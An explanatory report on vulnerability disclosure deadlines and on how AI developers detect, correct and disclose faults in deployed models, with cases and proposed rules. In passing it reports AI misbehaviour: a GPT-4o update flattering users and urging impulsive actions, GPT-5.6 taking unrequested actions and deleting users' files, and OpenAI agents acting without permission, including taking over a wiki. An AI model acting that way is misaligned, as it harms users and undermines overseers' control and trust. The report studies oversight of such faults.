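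A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, for example to read someone's messages. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Many people who look for vulnerabilities don't work for the vendor. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the vendor privately, gives it a fixed time to release a patch, and then publishes the details even if there is no patch. The time is counted from the finder's report, so the vendor can't choose a convenient date for when it learned of the flaw, as a carmaker can.

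### How long a deadline should be

A vendor's customers suffer most of the harm from a vulnerability. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, show that the vendor therefore usually releases a patch later than would be best for society. In their model, a public body decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release the patch. A shorter period of secrecy pushes the vendor to release the patch sooner, sometimes on the day of disclosure.

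Suppose, as an invented example, that a secret flaw costs society $1,000 a day and the vendor bears a quarter of that. Producing a patch in T days costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by T, so a 60-day patch costs $60,000 and a 120-day patch costs $30,000. If publishing the flaw makes attacks five times as frequent, the vendor's own loss rises from $250 to $1,250 a day.

| Finder publishes | Vendor patches on day | Days public without a patch | Total cost to society |
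|---|---|---|---|
| never | 120 | 0 | $150,000 |
| on day 90 | 90 | 0 | $130,000 |
| on day 60 | 60 | 0 | $120,000 |
| on day 45 | 54 | 9 | $157,000 |
| at once | 54 | 54 | $337,000 |

The 60-day deadline works best here. The vendor won't release a fix before day 54 whatever the finder does, so a shorter deadline only leaves customers exposed. In practice, nobody setting a deadline knows these costs, which differ between vendors.

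Vendors often argue that haste produces bad patches. Arora and colleagues find that a longer period of secrecy doesn't always produce a better one.

### What happened after disclosure

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether disclosure speeds up patches. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, with those of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of flaws to vendors and later publishes them. They estimated how disclosure changes the chance that a vendor with an unpatched flaw releases a patch at any given moment.

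Disclosure multiplied a flaw's daily chance of getting a patch by nearly two and a half. If that chance were 1 percent, half of such flaws would have a patch after about 69 days. At 2.5 percent, it would take about 28 days.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, made a simpler comparison by plotting how long the flaws in the team's 2001–2003 data went unpatched. The curves don't support the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. Flaws that become public early may differ from those that finders report quietly, for example in how dangerous they are, so the estimate of publicity's effect depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for this. The data also come from a time before most programs updated themselves.

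The 2010 study also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, whereas Eilert and colleagues found that carmakers took longer over severe defects. One reason may be that a vulnerability report usually explains how to reproduce the flaw. Engineers can then skip much of the search for a cause, a step that slows car recalls, and managers have less reason to doubt that the problem is real.

### Project Zero's deadlines

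Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If a vendor releases a patch in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. A vendor that promises a patch within 14 days after the deadline can get a grace period.

Before Google's Project Zero team adopted deadlines, its researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors choose when flaws were made public. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 85 percent of the flaws the team reported within 90 days and another 12 percent within the grace period. Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, one of which covered the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Vendors therefore had good reason to expect publication if they missed the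 deadline.

Schoen (2022) analysed the flaws reported from 2019 to 2021, and Google Project Zero has published the dates for individual flaws since mid-2025. The table combines Schoen's figures with counts from the team's *Reporting Transparency 2025* and from *Reporting Transparency*, which the team last updated on 3 November 2026.

| Flaws reported | Number | Fixed within 90 days | Time to fix |
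|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | 346 | 84% | 61 days on average |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | about two-thirds | median about 76 days |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 80% | median about 70 days |

The last row covers only flaws whose 90 days had run out. The median for all 2026 flaws that vendors had already fixed would be 42 days, but that figure leaves out the slow cases and 44 recent flaws that were still open. The first row leaves out a few unfixed flaws, so it looks slightly too good.

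Vendors seem to be missing more deadlines than they used to, though the recent samples are small and the team chooses which products to examine. Six of the 46 flaws from 2026 were still unpatched in November, and five of those were in Google's own Pixel phones and Android system. Google also took about 200 days to fix three flaws from 2025 in a video component of its phones. Phone software may take longer to test and release, and a firm may also worry less about bad publicity when its own employees publish the flaws.

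Writing a patch often takes less time than getting it to users. Schoen could follow each step for 75 flaws in three web browsers because their code is public. Chrome's developers took about 5 days to write a fix and another 25 to get it to users. For WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, writing the fix took about 12 days and getting it to users took another 61. Release schedules can therefore cause weeks of delay even when delivery is almost free.

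Google Project Zero also describes one vendor that responded 40 percent faster over seven years and another that doubled how often it released security updates. Both examples come from the team that designed the policy. Some vendors sped up by putting Project Zero's reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the gain came from delaying other fixes. Schoen warns that vendors may act faster on the team's reports than on most others because they know the team will publish.

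In July 2025 the team added an earlier, milder form of publicity. It announced that it would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). This tells attackers little, but customers can see how long a vendor has had a report without fixing the flaw. For cars, a public field for the awareness date would do something similar, except that the manufacturer would supply the date.

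### Does publicity help attackers?

Publishing an unpatched flaw also gives attackers information. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, but that disclosure also increased the frequency of attacks, which declined over time. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of 15 months. The timing of working attack code could give the advantage to either attackers or defenders.

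Google Project Zero replies that its reports usually cover only one of the several flaws an attacker needs to break into a device. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute for the published flaw. Vendors also tend to release a patch soon after missing a deadline, so a published flaw usually doesn't stay unpatched for long.

Delay also does harm if attackers already know about the flaw. Suppose attacks do one unit of harm each day before the flaw is published. A vendor free to choose its own date takes 180 days to release a patch, so the flaw does 180 units of harm. With a deadline, vendors patch 95 percent of flaws after 60 days, and the finder publishes the other 5 percent on day 90, 30 days before a patch. If publication makes attacks five times as harmful, the average flaw under a deadline does 69 units of harm. Publication would have to make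 attacks more than 79 times as harmful for the deadline to do more harm than letting the vendor choose.

But if no attacker knows about a flaw, publishing it before a fix is available does harm that waiting would not. The argument for a deadline therefore depends on how often attackers independently find the same flaws. Google Project Zero can't measure this exactly but considers such finds common enough to justify a deadline.

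Patching a flaw without disclosing it doesn't protect users much either. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what changed, so a silent fix can reveal the flaw to them while giving users no reason to hurry with the update.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI has made it much more likely that two people will find the same flaw. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its strongest models to search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of those flaws.

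*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings. Anthropic had reported 4,866 confirmed flaws that were still awaiting a fix and had marked 217 as fixed, so maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic recorded 11,813 new findings and only 15 new fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

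The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 flaws, or about 12 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, accepts part of Garrity's criticism but argues that Anthropic's figures don't support the rest. It also notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

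Even at 12 percent, maintainers are far behind, and publicity can't give them more time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. He confirmed six, all of low severity. Someone has to read every report to find the ones that matter. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

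Anthropic is nevertheless shortening its disclosure deadlines in 2027, from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and to 45 for all others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the reason is that AI makes others more likely to rediscover the same flaws. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to about 1,650 in two months, which gives some support for this, though some could be Anthropic's own repeated findings.

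In the invented example, rediscovery raises the daily cost of a secret flaw. If that cost rose from $1,000 to $4,000, the best date for a patch would move from day 60 to day 30. But if attacks after publication were no more costly than before, the vendor would still take until day 54. A 30-day deadline would then work only if patches were cheaper, perhaps because they were written with AI. A volunteer with hundreds of unread reports may miss the deadline even if doing so is very embarrassing.

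So far, little harm has followed publication. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. But many of those flaws already had patches when they became public, so the figure is weak evidence about the effects of publishing unpatched flaws.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 also requires vendors to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. The reporting rules apply from 11 September 2026 and cover most products with digital elements, including ones already on the market, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. A manufacturer has 24 hours after learning of such a vulnerability to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and it must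 also tell affected users.

An event triggers this duty, much as one does under the rule for medical devices, so a vendor can't postpone reporting by debating whether the flaw is serious. But a vendor that knows of a flaw nobody is exploiting doesn't have to report it under these rules, however long it has known.

The rest of the Act, including its fines, applies from 11 December 2027. Vendors will then have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed once an update is available, though they may wait until users have had a chance to install it if publishing sooner would be too risky. They must also ship security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. Together, these rules ban silent fixes and make them harder to hide among routine improvements. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company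 with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million, well above the maximum civil penalty for American carmakers.

### Defects that outsiders can't see

The evidence on deadlines concerns flaws found by outsiders. It doesn't show how quickly vendors act on flaws they find themselves, when no outsider has set a deadline. A vendor could meet every Project Zero deadline and still leave its own discoveries unfixed for years.

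Outsiders sometimes find safety defects, as a police officer and a university team did with GM's ignition switch. Neither had a customary deadline to give GM or an established place to publish. A system like Project Zero's might have forced GM to respond, but most of the evidence for such defects reaches only the manufacturer.

Publicity would also work differently for an ordinary safety defect. Publishing a software vulnerability makes attacks more likely, which puts pressure on the vendor but endangers its customers. Announcing a weak ignition switch does not make the car more dangerous, because nobody would attack it, and owners can then protect themselves, for instance by taking heavy keyrings off the key. The lack of attackers mostly removes the main objection to early publication, but also some of the pressure behind the two-and-a-half-fold effect.

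Outsiders can also catch silent fixes in downloadable software by comparing one version with the next. They can't make that comparison when a program runs only on its maker's servers, as many AI models do.

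## How AI developers correct deployed models now

A deployed model is an AI model that people outside its developer are using. Most of them use it through a chatbot or an app that sends their messages to the developer's computers, so the developer can correct the model for all of these users at once. By comparison, even Tesla's remote recalls missed a few percent of the cars. Correction methods differ in how fast they work and in what else they change.

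### Five ways to correct a model

The quickest correction is usually to change the system prompt, a set of written instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did this late one Sunday night in April 2025 to tone down an overly flattering model, then started a fuller correction the next day (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

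Side effects are hard to predict. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction added in April 2026 to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make it less wordy. The instruction limited text between the model's actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and found a 3 percent drop on one test. It now plans to run broad tests on each model for every change to that prompt.

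A developer can instead add a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones, but the model itself keeps its flaw. Filters also block many harmless requests, because dangerous ones are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95 percent of the dangerous requests and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity safeguards on its GPT-5.6 Sol model block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can get in the way of legitimate users, and lets them retry a request on a less capable model.

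Further training changes the model itself. The developer shows it good answers, then rewards it for answers that score well on several measures. Training can remove a flaw that a prompt or filter only hides, but it can also create one. The flattery of April 2025 came from a training update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

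A rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. A rollback also removes any improvements in the newer version, and it fixes a flaw only if the earlier version didn't have it.

Finally, a developer can withdraw a model and leave users with a different one or none. This takes the model away from people it never harmed. In Spier's buyback model, owners who value a risky product highly can keep it, but users of an AI model that runs on the developer's servers can't. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, collected complaints from Reddit in late August 2026. Some were popular posts accusing Google of abandoning Gemini 3.5 Pro, which the posters preferred. A few Reddit posts can't show how many users minded, but a withdrawal for safety reasons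 would presumably annoy people too.

Withholding a model mostly avoids this problem. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Copies beyond the developer's reach

Many businesses build products on a model by sending it requests through an interface called an API. Some developers let them choose between an alias, which the developer can point to a newer version at any time, and a snapshot, which stays fixed. A snapshot protects the customer's product from bad updates, but it also delays corrections made by retraining, which don't reach the customer until the customer switches versions or the developer retires the snapshot. The developer can still put a new filter in front of the snapshot.

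Cloud companies also serve other firms' models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later, according to Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026). The AI developer Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it for another 338 days. These look like ordinary retirements. A developer could presumably move faster over a serious danger, but it would need the cloud company's help to withdraw the model there.

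Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. After OpenAI's rollback, Marketing AI Institute quoted a commentator named Roetzer, who pointed out that nobody could roll back an open model in the same way. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users can ignore it or alter the old one. Unlike a carmaker running a recall, the developer has no list of owners to contact and doesn't know how many copies remain uncorrected.

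### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI watched reactions over the weekend, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began rolling back the update on Monday. It published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a much more detailed one on 2 May.

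OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic ChatGPT update after widespread reports from users and criticism from AI experts and former executives, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while, but OpenAI had no specific test for it.

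OpenAI made the first correction three days after the release began. The delay was longer if measured from when testers had doubts, but OpenAI doesn't say when that was.

Unlike a weak ignition switch, a chatbot's tendency to agree with people may please customers, so the fear of losing them won't always push a developer to correct it. Here, the trial users' approval helped to get the fault released. Publicity added pressure to correct it. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about AI, had heard from several journalists looking into the story by 30 April, and called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". Two days later, Willison welcomed the second as much more thorough.

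### Two quality faults at Anthropic

Between early August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs at times worsened the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters, and the system picked poorer answers more often than it should have. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that many users complained and that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems.

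Anthropic announced on 8 September that it had resolved two of the faults. A customer complained in a blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), that users had known for weeks. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had found the causes and put corrections in place by 12 September. It published a technical account on 17 September. Willison quotes its assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers who can't see what a developer has changed may suspect it of cutting costs, so staying silent can also hurt its business.

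The best-documented case of 2026 concerns Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users complained for about six weeks, and that they described very different symptoms because three changes had affected different groups at different times.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, because long pauses made the program look frozen. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model lost its record of why it was doing things. Anthropic added the limits on word counts on 16 April.

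| Fault | Reached users | Corrected | Full public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | 27–29 April | 2 May |
| Claude infrastructure bugs | from early August 2025 | by 12 September | 17 September |
| Claude Code, lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April (34 days) | 23 April |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April (15 days) | 23 April |
| Claude Code, word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April (4 days) | 23 April |

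The longest delay in correcting Claude Code followed Anthropic's decision to lower the tool's effort setting. Anthropic told users about the change inside the program, and they soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. The company first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users left it unchanged, and Anthropic reversed the decision after 34 days.

The bug behind the lost reasoning was harder to detect. It had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and two unrelated experiments made it difficult to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It says it could make the corrections because users sent in reports or posted examples that its staff could reproduce. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits, a modest form of compensation.

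Willison (2026) concluded that real problems had caused two months of complaints. None of these problems was a defect in the sense used for recalls, though, because a programming assistant that forgets things rarely puts anyone in danger.

### Deleted files

In its system card of 9 July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though it still did so rarely. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reported that by 15 July three developers had accused the new model of deleting files or live data. On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that the deletions happened mostly when users gave the model full access to their computers without the protections that normally confine it. According to the statement, the model tried to set up a temporary folder and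 deleted the user's home folder by mistake.

OpenAI explained the fault within a week of publishing the system card. But on 7 March a user had reported a mass deletion by the older GPT-5.4, also in full-access mode, in a forum post titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026). The post alone is not enough to establish whether the cause was the same. If it was, OpenAI had a warning sign 131 days before its explanation, and a rollback to GPT-5.4 would not have removed the fault.

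### Who found the faults, and what moved the firms

Users noticed all of these faults after release, although some OpenAI testers had sensed the flattery before release. Customers could see the faults themselves, complain publicly within hours and cancel their subscriptions. Neither OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025 nor Anthropic's of 23 April 2026 mentions a lawsuit or a regulator.

Both companies explained themselves when the fault was already widely known. They were in a similar position to a firm whose chance of discovery is close to 1. Such a firm gains little by staying silent, as the earlier comparison of reporting, fixing silently and waiting showed. The cases are much weaker evidence of what a developer does when only its own staff have noticed a fault.

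Developers seem to take longer to find faults that customers can't see. In 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its AI agents had acted without permission, mostly in training or testing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. For three of the four cases it added that week, all from June, the company didn't know what had happened until August or September. Slow detection therefore explains part of the delay, perhaps because no customers were there to complain.

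Outside researchers prompted at least one admission from OpenAI. On 4 September 2026 they published findings about an episode involving the company's agents. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI published six more cases on 16 September and introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

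### Updates that nobody announces

Many changes to a model are harder to notice than deleted files. Abraham and Bucknall studied whether outsiders can track these changes. They call an update silent if it materially changes how a system behaves for users and the developer doesn't disclose it. The term is broader than "silent fix" because it includes updates unrelated to safety. It also covers changes to the parts around the model, such as the system prompt, the filters, or the rules that decide which model answers a request.

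One researcher scored nine developers that offer their models through an API, using 29 questions worth up to 37 points. The researcher used more than 270 pieces of evidence from public documents, including archived web pages up to a year old, and from ordinary use of the APIs. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

OpenAI scored 23, Cohere 22, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek scored 15 each, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. The average was 16.4, or 44 percent of the maximum. Meta restricted access to its API during parts of the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

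| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| A public list of changes | 8 of 9 |
| Measured results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Descriptions of changes in a version's behaviour | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| The exact version behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to check that the model in use is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

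For the fourth row, the text of the study gives four developers and its scoring gives three.

The study does not measure what share of changes went undisclosed. That would take continuous monitoring over a long period, which Abraham and Bucknall leave to future work. They stress that a low score isn't evidence of deception, because the scores measure how well an outsider could follow a developer's changes. Developers announce new models and prices much more reliably than changes to models already in use.

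Even a well-documented model can be hard to trace. OpenAI published about forty pages of safety information on GPT-5, using the names gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. API customers can choose a dated snapshot, but the document doesn't identify which snapshot produced the results. DeepSeek used one model name for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

When a developer announces that it has corrected a dangerous fault, outsiders can query the model, but they can't confirm that every customer gets the corrected version or that the published test results apply to that version.

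Outsiders can also send a model the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers, and researchers have developed efficient ways to do this. However, the terms of service of six of the nine developers restrict or could discourage such testing. Cohere, which came second in the scoring, explicitly bans benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products.

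Better labelling is technically possible. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies in the study, identifies each version by a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes if they do. If a model's files are secret, though, outsiders would still have to trust that the servers run the labelled version.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague legal phrases such as "material change":

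- A capability trigger would require a full new safety evaluation if test scores or refusals shift beyond a threshold, or if the model gains a dangerous ability.
- A drift trigger would require updated documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from the earlier ones.
- A component trigger would require a logged disclosure within a set time whenever the developer changes a listed part of the system, such as the system prompt, a filter or the computing power allowed per answer.

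They offer the thresholds only as illustrations and concede that developers might tune their models to the fixed tests. They also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

The cases above suggest that test scores alone would miss many harmful changes. OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o looked good, and Anthropic's first tests of the word limits found no harm. A drift trigger might have caught GPT-4o's change of tone. The word limits and the lower reasoning effort would have set off the component trigger regardless of their expected effects. The bug that erased reasoning might not have, because it was in code outside the listed parts.

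China's filing rule for car software has the same advantage as the component trigger, since neither depends on the firm deciding that a change concerns safety. Both would also produce very long lists of changes.

### Why a notice may not be enough

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that disclosing every change would overwhelm users with information. They use "update opacity" to describe a situation in which users can't understand why a system now gives a different answer to the same input. The information they need may not exist because nobody recorded it, or it may be in a technical file that they have no time to find. Even users who have the information may be unable to act on it because it is too technical or abstract.

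Claude Code's reasoning setting may be an example of the last problem, since most users kept the lower default even after Anthropic added notices. But they may have been content with it.

Ferrario and Hatherley's main example is an invented hospital system that helps doctors decide whether to treat stroke patients on site or transfer them. After a software change to the hospital's scanners, the developer retrains the model. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfers more often for some elderly patients. The update breaks no rule, yet doctors who have learned over eight months when to trust the system are relying on outdated experience. If a patient then suffers because a doctor didn't know about the change, the developer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff.

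They propose that developers notify users when

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε.

Here m(t₀) is a list of measurements at the time of deployment, m(tᵢ) is the same list after update i, Δ is the distance between the two lists, and ε is a threshold. Suppose a hospital tracks accuracy and the share of patients over 75 whom the system recommends for transfer. An update moves accuracy from 90 to 91 percent and the transfer share from 20 to 27 percent. The changes add up to a distance of 8 points, so a threshold of 5 would trigger a notice. If the hospital tracked only accuracy, the distance would be 1 and doctors would not be notified.

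Comparing each version with the one originally deployed also catches gradual change. If three updates each move the measurements 2 points in the same direction, the third version is 6 points from the original and crosses a threshold of 5. A developer who compared each version only with the one before would measure 2 points each time and miss the change.

Someone has to choose the measurements and the threshold in advance, and a developer that wants to avoid sending notices has a reason to choose ones that rarely trigger them. Ferrario and Hatherley would at least make the developer document a decision not to notify users, so that others can review it later. They haven't tested their conceptual framework on real systems.

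Developers can log every change to a component and still give doctors only short notices. Ferrario and Hatherley want both, with the full records going to auditors. A doctor treating a stroke patient needs one sentence on the screen, but a regulator investigating a silent fix would need the full record.

### A thin record beside that for cars

Carmakers must send NHTSA a dated chronology with a defect report, and researchers have turned 2,120 of these chronologies into a data set. The dates for faults in AI models come from company blog posts, a status page, a forum and news reports, and developers may define the day a fault began or ended differently.

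Independent records can be unreliable too. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes harm to users "globally", but Sottiaux spoke of a handful of reports and Ticong had found three developers.

The sample also over-represents faults that quickly annoy paying customers. If a model gave slightly worse medical advice to a small group of patients, each would see only one plausible answer and have no reason to complain. Recall data also miss faults that people don't notice, but a car crash usually leaves a wreck, an insurance claim and sometimes a police report. Such evidence led outsiders to suspect GM's ignition switch.

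## What the evidence implies for rules on correcting AI models

Legislators who want AI developers to correct their models faster could borrow several rules that govern cars, medical devices and software, but there is usually stronger evidence that the problem each rule targets exists than that the rule would solve it.

### What the law requires now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers companies that train frontier models, the largest and most capable kind. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January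 2027. Illinois has a similar law.

These laws are mainly about disasters. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, uses similar figures and counts only the harm from a single incident, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). GM's compensation fund paid for 124 deaths from the ignition switch, but they happened in many separate crashes. An AI fault that killed as many people in separate incidents would not meet the bill's definition.

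The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a recall rule. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements. It must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most systems, and to August 2028 for AI inside products with their own safety rules. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A chatbot with a dangerous fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone would generally fall outside both duties.

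| Law | What starts the clock | Time to report | Largest civil fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle rules | the firm knew, or should have known, of a defect | 5 working days | about $139 million for a related series |
| California SB 53 | the developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | the developer determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that one has occurred | 72 hours | $3 million for repeat violations |
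| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | the provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 after a death | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to preserve records of failures and keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off a model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

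AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it is voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor could find a fix that a developer made without disclosing it, but only if the auditor's job includes checking changes to models already in use.

### How large a penalty has to be

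Changing a system prompt costs a developer almost nothing, so the repair cost hardly affects whether it reports the change. By the earlier comparison, a firm then prefers reporting to a silent fix only if the penalty for concealment F is large enough, given the disclosure cost D and the chance of discovery s:

F > D(1 − s)/s.

Suppose disclosure would cost $20 million. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $20 million × 0.9/0.1, or $180 million. With a 50 percent chance, it has to exceed only $20 million.

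The law could also reduce what early reporters lose. If a firm loses only $10 million when it reports promptly, but still loses $20 million when someone else exposes it, the condition becomes F > 10/s − 20.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if early reporters lose half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $180 million | $80 million |
| 20% | $80 million | $30 million |
| 50% | $20 million | none |

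Under California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, this firm would report only if it thought discovery was at least 95 percent likely. A European fine of 3 percent on a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, enough to make it report even if the chance of discovery were below 10 percent. But if the law doesn't require a report, the fine is zero, and a silent fix is always cheaper for the firm than reporting.

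The $20 million figure is hypothetical, and the required penalty rises in proportion to it. If disclosing a fault would cost a developer $200 million, the required penalty is $1.8 billion at a 10 percent chance of discovery. The calculation also assumes that the developer cares only about expected costs, and it leaves out staff who would report a danger because they think it is right.

### A clock that starts on a recorded date

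Firms choose a favourable date for when they learned of a defect if they can, as GM and Toyota did. AI developers could do the same with California's reporting deadline, which runs from the discovery of an incident, because someone at the developer has to decide when a puzzling log counts as discovering one.

New York's wording is harder to evade. Its 72-hour period can also start when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Internal messages could then show that the developer had those facts before it admitted concluding that an incident had occurred.

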